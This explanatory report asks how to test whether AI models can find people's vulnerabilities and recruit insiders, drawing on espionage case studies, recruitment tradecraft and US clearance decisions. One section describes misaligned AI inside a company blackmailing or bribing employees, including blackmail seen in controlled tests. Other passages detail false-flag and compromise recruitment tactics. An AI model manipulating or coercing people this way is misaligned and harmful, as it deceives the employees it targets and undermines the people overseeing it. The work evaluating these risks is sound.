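# Testing whether AI models can find personal vulnerabilities and use them to recruit insiders

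## What is insider recruitment, and what would an AI have to do to carry it out?

Insider recruitment means getting someone who already has access to an organisation's information, systems or premises to misuse that access for an outside party. Intelligence services do it to obtain state secrets, and criminals do it to commit fraud or get into computer networks. A recruiter has to work out who has the access, what they want or fear, and what sort of stranger they might listen to. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a great deal of text about someone and hold a conversation, so intelligence professionals and AI researchers now ask whether they could do part of the recruiter's job.

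A convincing recruitment letter is weak evidence that an AI can recruit insiders, because it doesn't show whether the weakness it plays on is real or whether anyone would reply. Better evidence would show a model finding something true and useful about a particular person, using it in an approach that people accept, and doing this better than a patient recruiter could with a search engine.

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. For recruitment, the most relevant insiders are people who have authorised access now. CISA's definition of an insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and people can likewise be recruited with or without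 knowing it. An engineer who knowingly sells source code to a competitor is a recruit, and so is one who answers paid questions from a fake consulting firm without realising who reads the answers. Many insider incidents involve no recruiter, such as when an employee mistypes an email address or steals files over a missed promotion. CISA calls insiders who work with an outsider "collusive threats".

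A vulnerability is a need, grievance, loyalty, habit or secret that makes a person easier to recruit. It becomes leverage when a recruiter can act on it, by threat or by offer. For example, a bank clerk's gambling debts give a gang leverage if the gang knows about them and can pay them off. A model could therefore score well for listing vulnerabilities without producing anything a recruiter could use. It could also score well without doing any research, because most employees would like more money and many feel undervalued, so a profile that lists these traits will be right about a lot of people. A fair test has to allow for the base rate, which is how common a trait is in general.

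### The recruitment cycle

A case officer recruits and runs human sources for an intelligence service. Burkett's 2013 article *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes this work as a cycle of six steps. Each step requires a skill that a test of an AI model could in principle measure.

| Stage | What the case officer does | Skill a test could measure |
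|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Identifies people who could meet an intelligence need | Picking out, from an organisation's records, the people whose jobs give the relevant access |
| Assessing | Checks that access and begins to work out motives, vulnerabilities and suitability | Describing a person's real wants and pressures, with few false claims |
| Developing | Builds a relationship, keeps assessing, and sees how the person responds to first requests | Holding a consistent conversation over days or weeks and gaining trust |
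| Recruiting | Secures the person's agreement to cooperate | Getting people to agree to something that costs them |
| Handling | Trains the recruit, sets tasks and collects the results | Keeping cooperation going and noticing stress or invented information |
| Handing over or ending contact | Passes the recruit to another officer or closes the relationship | Transferring trust to someone new |

Spotting and assessing are the easiest of these stages to test, because a tester who writes a fictional person's file knows the right answers. Tests of developing and recruiting need a conversation partner who has a reason to say no. Handling can last for years, so ordinary experiments can't cover most of it.

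High scores on separate stages can overstate how often a model would complete all of them. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the first four stages 80 per cent of the time. If the successes are independent, it gets through all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They probably aren't independent. A wrong guess during assessment can spoil every later stage, while a good conversation can correct a poor profile, since case officers keep assessing people as they get to know them. Testers can't tell from separate scores which effect is larger.

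### MICE

Case officers traditionally sort the motives for spying into four categories, abbreviated MICE. *Money* covers cash and what it can buy, such as schooling for children or a way out of a bad situation. *Ideology* covers belief in a cause that the recruiter's side seems to serve. *Compromise*, or coercion, covers blackmail and the fear of punishment for something the person has done. *Ego* covers the wish for recognition, and often for revenge on an employer who withheld it.

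Burkett raises a separate objection, that the list trains recruiters to look for weaknesses that give them control. People coerced into espionage "rarely make ideal agents", because they are resentful and do only enough to stay out of trouble, and CIA training discourages coercion. Burkett would rather have officers learn the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence, which are reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (people's tendency to follow what others do).

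If Burkett is right, a test that rewards a model only for finding compromising secrets measures the skill that professional recruiters value least. The test would need to give more weight to finding what a person wants but lacks, and to seeming to be the person who can provide it. It should still include coercion, because a criminal who needs a single favour from an employee has little reason to worry about resentment years later.

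### Who might use such a capability

States are the obvious users of AI for recruiting insiders. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), predicts that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran will use AI to pick out recruitment targets inside US intelligence. Criminals usually recruit insiders for fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage, according to CISA. Companies have a motive too, since employees of a rival may know its prices, designs or plans.

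An AI system might also recruit insiders for its own goals. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) raises the possibility that such a system, running inside the company that built it, could use compromising information or promised rewards to sway employees. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists blackmail among the behaviours that researchers have seen in controlled tests, but adds that a model which behaves this way in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so in use. The paper focuses on the AI system itself as an insider, and notes that most official definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" and so may leave AI systems out. That is a separate problem from AI recruiting people, but the two can occur together. *I'm Sorry Dave*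 (2025), which examines AI and personnel security, describes an outside party subverting an organisation's own AI system and using it for advice on how to trick the staff.

CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026 to add guidance on AI, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The new material covers AI that manipulates employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. It is hard to know how often any of this already happens, because capable insiders hide. *I'm Sorry Dave* notes that organisations also tend to wrongly take a lack of evidence of insider threats as evidence that there are none.

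### Two arguments about AI and human intelligence

Intelligence professionals have published two main positions on how AI will affect recruitment. SCSP expects more of the technology and argues that AI can assist every stage of the cycle. Its "digital case officer" would search public and leaked data for people with access, infer their motives, hold long conversations under a false identity, frame the eventual request around a person's grievances, and advise the recruit on security. Much of the argument depends on volume, since one system could conduct hundreds of conversations at once.

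Even a model that is poor at persuasion could recruit an insider if it approached enough people. If each approach independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 approaches would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one recruit. This calculation ignores the people who report the contact. For an intelligence service, a few reports to the authorities might do more harm than the recruit is worth, but a criminal group sending messages from abroad has less to lose.

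SCSP based its conclusions on workshops with intelligence practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and on its own research in unclassified sources. The paper reports no tests of a model. Its opening scene, in which an officer in 2028 recruits a foreign researcher with an AI system's help, is fiction written by a language model, and the pages on capabilities describe what might be possible if technology were the only limit. The paper is also inconsistent on the most important point, whether AI can build the trust that recruitment requires. It describes AI building rapport and trust over months of conversation, but it also says that building enough trust for betrayal is "a complex psychological and emotional process that an algorithm cannot perform". It recommends a team in which AI does the searching and early contact and a human officer does the rest.

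Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more valuable. Cheap AI will give every country good technical collection, so the secrets that only a person can reach will give a greater advantage. Fake calls and documents will flood electronic channels, and an insider can say which ones are real. If AI weakens trust in electronic messages or breaks their encryption, face-to-face meetings and dead drops (hidden places for leaving material) will regain their old use. If Mulligan is right, demand for insiders will grow even if AI is not a good recruiter.

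Mulligan, who defends the role of human spies, writes that the best models already rival people at persuasion "in specific, bounded settings". He suggests that case officers talk through how to approach a source with a secured model, as they would with a colleague. Espionage is far from a bounded setting, because an insider who agrees to spy risks prison, a career and a family, while someone who changes an opinion after a chat with a model loses nothing by it. Despite his optimism about persuasive machines, Mulligan also observes that as tailored messages become common, it becomes rational to put less trust in anything that does not come in person. Success rates from today's experiments may therefore fall as people adjust.

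Both papers are arguments and contain no measurements. Mulligan says the article is about what intelligence services ought to do and makes few claims about what they are doing. Both authors have a background in intelligence work, which gives their account of the job some authority but can't show how well a model performs it.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and proxy tasks

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats a model as having a capability if, roughly, it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. Propensity is what the model tends to do. A model's refusal to write a blackmail note is some evidence about its propensity but almost none about its capability, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Capability is therefore the main worry when states or criminals use a model. Propensity matters just as much when a misaligned system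 acts on its own, because nobody is telling it to try.

A model can use manipulative tactics often without being good at changing people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants. In the conversations about public policy, the model had a hidden goal of changing the participant's mind. When the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one. When it had only the goal, 8.8 per cent did. Across the studies, how often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure success. General ability is also a poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether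 models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety score.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to combine capability and propensity. In its model, the chance of success on a task rises with capability along an S-shaped curve. For propensity, the model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is less likely when the tendency is too weak or too strong. Capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The experiments used simple multiple-choice tasks on traits such as risk aversion, so applying the model to recruitment is a guess. It is a plausible one, because a recruiter can fail by never making the request or by making it on the first day.

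Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, insist that the comparison group must have ordinary tools such as web search, since otherwise the model gets credit for what a search engine already provides. They recommend three conditions (people alone, the model alone, and people with the model) and define uplift as a ratio:

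U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone)

If 5 novices in 100 produce a workable approach with a search engine and 20 in 100 do so with a model, U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 4. If no one can do the task unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. Studies should report the raw rates as well, because a higher U can mean fewer added successes. A rise from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100 gives a U of only 2 but adds ten times as many successes. The model-alone condition is especially important for recruitment, because a model that gives an experienced case officer no uplift could still matter if it can run hundreds of mediocre approaches by itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids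 "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, when access to AI may make no difference or make people perform worse.

No ethical study can recruit real insiders to commit real crimes, so researchers have to measure a harmless proxy task instead. It is difficult to show that results on the proxy predict results on the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking each proxy against similar harmless tasks first, and moving on to less similar ones only if the proxy predicts unseen results with an R² above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. That threshold is modest, and the checks cannot extend to recruiting real insiders. A volunteer who gives a chatbot a made-up password may resemble an employee who gives a stranger a real one, but the volunteer has nothing at stake, and the stakes are a large part of what a recruiter has to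 overcome.

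## What do past espionage cases show about who spied and why?

More than half of the Americans known to have spied since 1947 volunteered, meaning that they approached a foreign government, or tried to, before it approached them. An AI system that searched personal data for potential recruits would therefore have been unnecessary in most known cases. The cases are still the best evidence available on why people spy and how much of their motivation a stranger could have discovered beforehand.

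### 209 Americans

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, gives the fullest public count. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, sorted into three groups by the year they began. Coders took the details from press reports, biographies and other published accounts, and searched classified files for some of the missing information. In the table, a person's main motive is the only one the coders found or, if they found several, the one they ranked first.

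| | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited them | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Family or friends recruited them | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
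| Main motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows leave out two people whose route into spying is unknown. Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually about work, and ingratiation is the wish to win the favour of a relative, a friend or a case officer. The motive rows leave out the few people who spied for thrills or recognition.

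About 60 per cent of the people who began spying after 1990 volunteered, and 40 per cent were recruited. Foreign services recruited about 60 per cent of those recruits, and family or friends recruited the rest. Foreign services therefore brought in only 16 people, about a quarter of the whole group, through anything like the recruitment cycle.

The true share of spies recruited by professionals is probably higher than in the known cases, because volunteers are easier to catch. Volunteers most often contact an embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to want American secrets. Its agents also pose as foreign officers and wait for would-be spies to make an offer. Authorities stopped 19 of the 67 people in the latest group before they had passed on anything. Spies whom a professional has chosen and taught to avoid attention are more likely to go undetected and so be missing from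 the data.

In Herbig's latest group, 37 of the 67 people, or 55 per cent, had money as at least one of their motives. The summary's figure of 28 per cent is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded, which averaged about two per person. Recognition and ingratiation hardly show in the table, but recognition played some part for 18 people, though it was the main motive of only one, and ingratiation played some part for 22. A model that gave each person a single motive would miss many of these motives.

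The coders never interviewed anyone, and Herbig calls their ranking of motives subjective. Some of the change over time also comes from the wider range of offences in the third group. Classic espionage, which means passing national defence secrets to a foreign government, accounts for 94 per cent of the first group, 95 per cent of the second and 78 per cent of the third. The rest of the third group includes people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or acted as unregistered foreign agents. Herbig lists this wider range of offences among the likely reasons for the rise in divided loyalties.

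An appendix to the study covers personal crises in the six months before people began to spy. Sixty-eight of the 209, or 33 per cent, were reportedly having trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair, 19 had separated or divorced, and seven had lost a relative or close friend. For some people the coders also identified a trigger, an event that seemed to prompt them to act. This was an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases and a conflict at work or with another person in another 16. These are minimum figures, because Herbig's data were incomplete and crises that nobody wrote about could not be counted. If triggers work as described, timing matters as much as character, and a profile built from last year's data could miss the month in which a person might agree to spy.

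Small Wars Journal republished Herbig's study in September 2025 without extending it past 2015. More recent counts cover different populations. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. This count is far higher than Herbig's 67, mainly because it uses a much wider definition. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) applied the approach of the large American studies to convictions in European NATO and EU countries from 2010 to 2021.

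The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024 and linked 47 to Russia, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. The most common method in these cases was photographing targets such as parliament buildings and military transports, Nordic Defence Sector reported. Much of that work needs no inside access, since a recruiter who only wants photographs of a railway line can hire almost anyone. The European totals are therefore weaker evidence about insiders than their size suggests.

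### What convicted spies told interviewers

Project Slammer, a study by the US intelligence agencies in the 1980s, asked convicted spies why they had spied. Its research proposal, *Understanding Espionage*, outlined prison interviews and psychological tests with people who had used up their appeals and received immunity from further prosecution. Because convicted spies might lie, the researchers also planned to interview spouses, lovers and former colleagues. They wanted to study typical cases as well as sensational ones.

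The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes how the interviewees, all men at that point, saw themselves when they began spying. They felt special and deserving, were unhappy with their situation, and felt they lacked easier ways out of it. They considered spying a victimless crime and separate from their job, which they believed they were still doing well. Most had volunteered to spy. Almost all first thought of spying after reaching a position of trust.

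That last finding limits what a recruiter can learn from old data. If people usually first think of spying while on the job, their school records, early arrests and teenage posts date from before they had considered it. The finding also fits an observation in *Understanding Espionage* from the psychologists who screened CIA applicants, that a number of spies had looked psychologically unremarkable beside their peers and circumstances seemed to have made the difference. However, the interim report does not give the number of interviews and describes its findings as work in progress.

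### Burkett's alternative to MICE

The traditional list of motives, MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego), does not explain some of these cases well. Someone who feels deserving and overlooked may ask for money but want something else. Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three spies with money motives and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure drove all three. Burkett argues that an officer who attributes a recruit's cooperation to money alone will treat a committed person as hired help, and may lose them. American officers in the Second World War, by contrast, learned not to try to buy people.

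Cialdini's six principles, which Burkett prefers to MICE, describe how people come to agree to things:

- *Reciprocation*: people feel obliged to return a favour, even a small one they did not ask for. They also tend to accept a modest request from someone who has just given up a bigger one.
- *Authority*: people defer to someone who seems to speak for a powerful organisation.
- *Scarcity*: an opportunity looks more valuable when it may soon disappear.
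- *Commitment and consistency*: people who have agreed to something minor want their later behaviour to match it.
- *Liking*: people say yes more readily to someone who resembles them and seems to understand them.
- *Social proof*: people feel safer doing what they believe others have done.

Commitment and consistency is the easiest of these to see in real cases. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes a spy ring in the US Army in Germany whose members recruited one another. Clyde Conrad, a retired sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, first had a younger soldier take photographs of people he was meeting and carry cash across borders, and the theft of classified documents came later. Conrad looked for young soldiers who were short of money and already broke rules, and he could find them because he had worked among them.

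Burkett also proposes judging a relationship by the case officer's influence over the recruit, rather than control, the term officers have tended to use. Signs of influence include whether the recruit reveals where information came from, admits to not knowing something, and follows instructions for meeting safely. These are all things the recruit does, so they show whether the persuasion worked.

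The six principles have weaknesses as an explanation of why people spy. Cialdini's evidence comes from low-stakes requests, and one of the stories Burkett retells is about a Boy Scout selling chocolate bars. Nearly every friendship involves favours and liking, so anyone who reviews a successful recruitment will find the principles in it. They would probably find them in failed recruitments too, but Burkett does not compare the two. MICE and the six principles also explain different things. For example, debt may explain why someone listens to an offer, and liking may explain why they accept it from a particular stranger.

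### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer responsible for counterintelligence on Soviet operations, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000. According to *Ames*, a US government security-education text, he was under financial pressure from his divorce and remarriage, and claimed he had planned a one-off swindle. He gave the KGB, the Soviet security service, the names of two supposed CIA sources whom he knew to be KGB plants. He soon betrayed the CIA's most important real sources in the Soviet Union, ten of whom were executed. He kept spying until his arrest in 1994 and received about $2.5 million.

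Two accounts explain how the swindle turned into nine years of espionage. Burkett credits Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, who told Ames that his safety was the KGB's only concern and that it could not protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then wrote out a list of names. That version comes from Cherkashin's own memoir. Ames told a US senator that he had carried on because he realised he had crossed a line and could not go back. Cherkashin's skill was decisive in the first account, but almost any KGB officer would have succeeded in the second. Both men had reasons to prefer their own version, so we can't tell how much the recruiter's skill added, even in a case this thoroughly investigated.

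Before Ames volunteered to spy, a well-placed guest at diplomatic parties could have learned more about him than a stranger searching records. Police records held an arrest for drunkenness in 1962 and two driving offences from 1963 and 1965, all about 20 years old by then. His divorce and debts would probably have left traces in court and credit files, and these are the most useful things a search of public or breached data might have found. Other facts were visible only to people who moved in his circles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a loud, drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception in Mexico City, and an affair with a Colombian diplomat, who sat on the board of a local association with a KGB officer.

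Aldrich Ames's CIA files contained signs of professional disappointment, including a damning appraisal from his first foreign posting, in Turkey, and two memos about his behaviour at office Christmas parties. His supervisors apparently never saw the memos. Even investigators with official access missed the pattern when a routine background check in 1983 found no serious alcohol problem.

Those files also contained favorable information about Ames. According to the CIA inspector general's summary, printed in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994), he ranked in the top tenth of officers at his grade in early 1982. An accurate profile from that year might have described him as a rising officer. The most famous clue, his cash purchase of a $540,000 house, dates from after he began to spy, so it could have helped an investigator catch him but could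 not have helped a recruiter. The KGB also did not have to find Ames, because he approached it himself.

### Tai Shen Kuo, Gregg Bergersen and James Fondren

Tai Shen Kuo, whose case Herbig describes in detail, had to find people who could give him information. He was a Taiwanese-born businessman in Louisiana who made friends easily, and a contact who worked for the Chinese government asked him to learn what he could from acquaintances with government jobs.

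One of them was James Fondren, a neighbour who belonged to the same country club. Fondren had just retired from the Air Force and was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo became its first and only client. He paid between $800 and $1,500 each for opinion papers on Asian affairs, which he said were for an academic friend in Hong Kong. He also took Fondren to China to meet the friend, who was the government contact. In 2001, after Kuo had been paying him for years, Fondren went back to work for the US military and regained a Top Secret clearance. He kept writing papers for Kuo, and some of them now contained classified information.

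Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retirement and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan that would need partners. This was a false flag approach, in which the recruiter lies about whom the recruit will work for. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan, but it was going to China. Kuo took him to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where he paid for Bergersen's gambling, and asked for unclassified reports before secret ones. A hidden FBI camera recorded Kuo tucking a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

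Herbig lists money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. Bergersen denied that money was a motive and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Fondren also seems to have spied for money, and perhaps for recognition.

Some of what Kuo used was easy to see. Neighbours could know about Fondren's Air Force career and his new business, and today both would probably appear on a professional networking site. Bergersen's employer would have been fairly easy to discover, and stolen bank or casino records might have shown his gambling. His hopes for retirement are the sort of thing people mention in conversation. But such wants were common among officers and officials near retirement, and they did not show who would hand over secrets. Kuo found that out by spending time and money on two people and gradually asking for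 more. Data could have helped him choose whom to meet, but he could not have learned from it how Bergersen would react to the first request for something secret.

Kuo's false flag depended on Bergersen's loyalties, which a list of vulnerabilities would leave out. Kuo needed a story that Bergersen could accept, and helping Taiwan, a partner of the United States, was more acceptable than helping China. A recruiter who understood Bergersen's debts and habits but misjudged his loyalties might have frightened him off.

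### Roy Rhodes and the rarity of coercion

Roy Rhodes, an American army sergeant who ran the garage at the US embassy in Moscow, is a classic case of sexual compromise. Around Christmas 1951 he went drinking with Russian mechanics from the garage and woke up beside a Russian woman, who later told him she was pregnant. Rhodes wanted to hide the affair from his wife, and Soviet officers used this to make him cooperate. They also paid him. Rhodes gave this account in 1957 as a prosecution witness at the New York trial of the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel.

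A stranger could have learned where Rhodes worked and that his family was not with him, and the Soviet government, which issued the visas, knew both. The compromising secret did not exist before that evening, so nobody could have found it in any record. If the evening was a trap, as it appears to have been, the recruiters created their own leverage, and data helped them only to choose a man who was alone and within reach and who had something to lose.

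Cases like this are common in films but rare in Herbig's data. Coercion played a part for only 11 of the 209 people. It was the main motive for five in the earliest group and for nobody who began spying after 1979. Under-reporting is unlikely to explain these low numbers, because arrested spies have good reason to claim that someone forced them. Herbig points to two changes that removed the usual threats. Communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell, and growing acceptance of homosexuality removed the most common sexual secret used for blackmail.

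Burkett's view that coerced agents do poor work would also explain the low figure, since services that share it would seldom try to recruit people this way. He adds that an officer who meets a resentful agent abroad, where both may be breaking the law, risks betrayal or violence. This is a professional's judgement, and the count is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. Herbig's database records blackmail that ended in espionage. It omits people who were threatened and reported it, as well as cases where nobody made a threat, so it can't show how often blackmail succeeds. It also offers little evidence about coercion by criminals.

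### What the case files leave out

All of these studies count spies who were caught, and who gets caught depends heavily on chance. The FBI found Kuo because his name was in the address book of another suspect it was investigating in California. It looked into Fondren because agents happened to arrest Kuo at Fondren's house. Without that address book, all three men might be missing from Herbig's 209. Spies who were never discovered may have had different motives, fewer visible troubles or better case officers.

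The record is also skewed toward famous spies. Taylor and Snow (1997), who collected about 40 facts on each spy they studied, found several books about people such as Ames and almost nothing about many others. People and language models that learn about spies from this literature will therefore learn mostly from a few famous cases.

Nearly all the motives in these files were described after the arrest, often by people with something to gain. Ames's case has several explanations. He spoke of debts, and later said that what mattered about the money was "what it said about me". His wife blamed arrogance. Each explanation is plausible, so a test that treated one as correct would measure whether the model agreed with whoever wrote the file.

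The files also make these cases look clearer than they were at the time. *Ames* states that it leaves out Ames's good qualities and that no one had all the facts it brings together before his arrest. The CIA inspector general's team prepared a psychological profile that found a troubled employee with a significant potential for harm, but only after Ames was in prison. A fictional file modelled on such an account would be much easier for an AI to interpret correctly than the records of a person when nobody yet knows whether they will spy.

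The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. A third of Herbig's spies had trouble with debt. Debt would help a recruiter identify likely spies only if it were less common among their colleagues, for whom Herbig has no figures. The ideal comparison group would be people with the same jobs and troubles who turned down a similar approach, but they rarely appear in files. Camp mentions a few. Conrad invited at least four army colleagues to join an illegal moneymaking scheme, and none reported him. One later explained that he had assumed Conrad "had something going", like almost everyone else in the army at the time.

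## What does security vetting count as a vulnerability, and how well does it predict?

Case files on spies leave out the colleagues who had the same debts and disappointments but never spied. Security vetting covers both groups. *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions* (Miller, 2018) reports that about 5.1 million Americans held a security clearance in 2014. Very few of them will ever spy. The US government checks these people for weaknesses that a recruiter might use, and it publishes the criteria. Vetting still reveals little about how well those weaknesses predict spying, because officials refuse clearances to the people they consider too risky, and no one can observe whether those people would have spied if they had been given access to secrets.

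### How a US clearance decision works

An official called an adjudicator reads the results of a background investigation and decides whether the person may hold a clearance. Since June 2017, all US executive agencies have used the same criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent.

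The directive contains 13 guidelines. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven concern conduct and health: sexual behaviour, personal conduct (mainly honesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The other three cover the handling of protected information, outside activities such as second jobs, and the use of computer systems.

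Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that mitigate it. For example, a drink-driving incident raises a concern about alcohol, and completing treatment and then changing one's drinking habits can mitigate it. The adjudicator must also judge the "whole person", using nine factors that include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, and whether someone could use it to put pressure on them. There is no points system. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal. Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

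Some mitigating conditions depend on whether a weakness still gives anyone leverage. A secret affair is a concern because a blackmailer could threaten to reveal it, but the concern shrinks if the affair "no longer serves as a basis for coercion". A model working from old records could find the affair but miss that the person's spouse and employer already know.

The guidelines only partly match the motives in Herbig's espionage cases. They cover money and divided loyalties well, and these were the two most common main motives after 1990. No guideline is devoted to resentment of an employer or the wish for recognition, although an adjudicator can consider disruptive behaviour at work. Coercion comes up throughout the directive but is rare in Herbig's cases. Vetting may have helped make it rare by keeping out people whom a foreign service could blackmail, but that can't be tested with Herbig's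 data. Some items on the list would be useless to a recruiter, such as unexplained wealth, which counts against an applicant because it may be the proceeds of espionage.

According to RAND, a person with a clearance can see classified information only if they also need it for their official duties. A test of spotting should therefore give little credit to a model that only picks out people who mention a clearance on their CVs.

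British vetting covers similar topics. Its more intrusive checks, known as Developed Vetting, include a long interview and a review of the person's finances. The main difference for researchers is that Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel hears cases in private, while the United States published about a thousand decisions a year between 1996 and 2016.

### Continuous vetting

Under the older US system, agencies reviewed cleared staff every five to ten years. HSToday reported that a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaces these reviews with continuous vetting, which draws on technology and private-sector data. Continuous vetting could catch crises that begin between one review and the next.

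More frequent checks also create more opportunities for error. If a yearly check wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal staff, and each year's errors are independent, about 10 per cent will face at least one false alarm in ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). However, the errors would probably fall on many of the same people each year, such as those with complicated finances. Fewer people would then be affected, but some would be investigated repeatedly.

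### How judges treat debt

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) decides disputed clearance cases, many involving employees of defence contractors. Its judges publish their reasoning without the applicants' names. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01084*, Harvey (2026) ruled on the clearance of a 40-year-old video operations lead with 12 overdue debts totalling about $70,000.

The government first had to produce evidence of a disqualifying condition, and the man's unpaid debts qualified. He then had to explain or mitigate them. He had resolved four of the smaller debts. Harvey also accepted that the man was keeping up with court-ordered payments on the largest, about $33,000 in child support, and that his divorce was largely beyond his control. But the man thought his former wife should pay three of the other debts, worth about $23,937, and he planned to wait for them to drop off his credit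 report. Harvey refused the clearance because the man had not shown that he was unable to make more progress sooner.

This file would be less useful to a recruiter than the refusal suggests. The man had more than $100,000 in a retirement account and seemed in no hurry to pay his creditors, so an offer of money might not have tempted him. The finance guideline also requires judges to consider self-control and judgement, which matter for protecting secrets even if nobody offers a bribe.

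Seven weeks later, Curry (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01243*, granted a clearance to a cybersecurity specialist and former army chaplain who had built up about $91,000 of delinquent debt. He had borrowed about $150,000 for two luxury cars while he owed federal tax, and Curry found that he had not acted responsibly. But the applicant had since paid most of the tax, settled or caught up on the other debts, and hired financial advisers. He also earned $411,000 a year and had held a clearance for 21 years.

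A model that ranked these two men by the delinquent debt they had built up would put them in the wrong order. Repayment also mattered in a case involving less debt, *ISCR Case No. 14-02686*, in which Harvey (2016) granted a clearance to an applicant who had 13 debts totalling $17,642 and a record of paying them down.

### Clearance decisions as test material

Decisions like these could provide expert-labelled cases for testing how well a model assesses people. A tester could give the model the facts of a case and ask which guidelines apply, which mitigating conditions the person meets, and how the judge ruled. Miller built a dataset of 20,514 decisions from 1996 to 2016 and matched sections of the clearance application form to the MICE motives, such as financial records to money, and marital status and relatives to coercion.

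Before using the decisions in a test, the tester would have to remove the judge's analysis and any statement of the outcome, which some decisions give in the first paragraph. The findings of fact may still reveal the outcome, because the judge chose which details to include after reaching a conclusion. Recent decisions are more useful because models may have seen older ones in training. The applicants are real people, so a careful tester would base fictional files on their cases rather than ask a model to profile them.

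The labels record a judgement of risk, not whether anyone later betrayed a secret. Harvey's 2026 decision describes the task as extrapolating about "potential, rather than actual, risk", and adds that a refusal implies nothing about the applicant's loyalty. The system also favours refusal. The US Supreme Court has held that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Many people labelled too risky would therefore never have done harm.

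These cases are also an unusual sample because they omit people whose background checks raised no concern and people who did not contest a refusal. A case's label can change for procedural reasons even when nothing about the applicant has changed. *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reports that a Pentagon legal memo stopped the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Defense Department's main vetting agency, from holding its own clearance hearings and voided the decisions based on them.

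A model that agreed with DOHA's judges 95 per cent of the time would have shown that it could apply the government's rules to a complicated personal history. That skill is relevant to assessing a potential recruit, but the agreement would be weak evidence that the model could tell who would accept a recruiter's offer.

### The critical-path model

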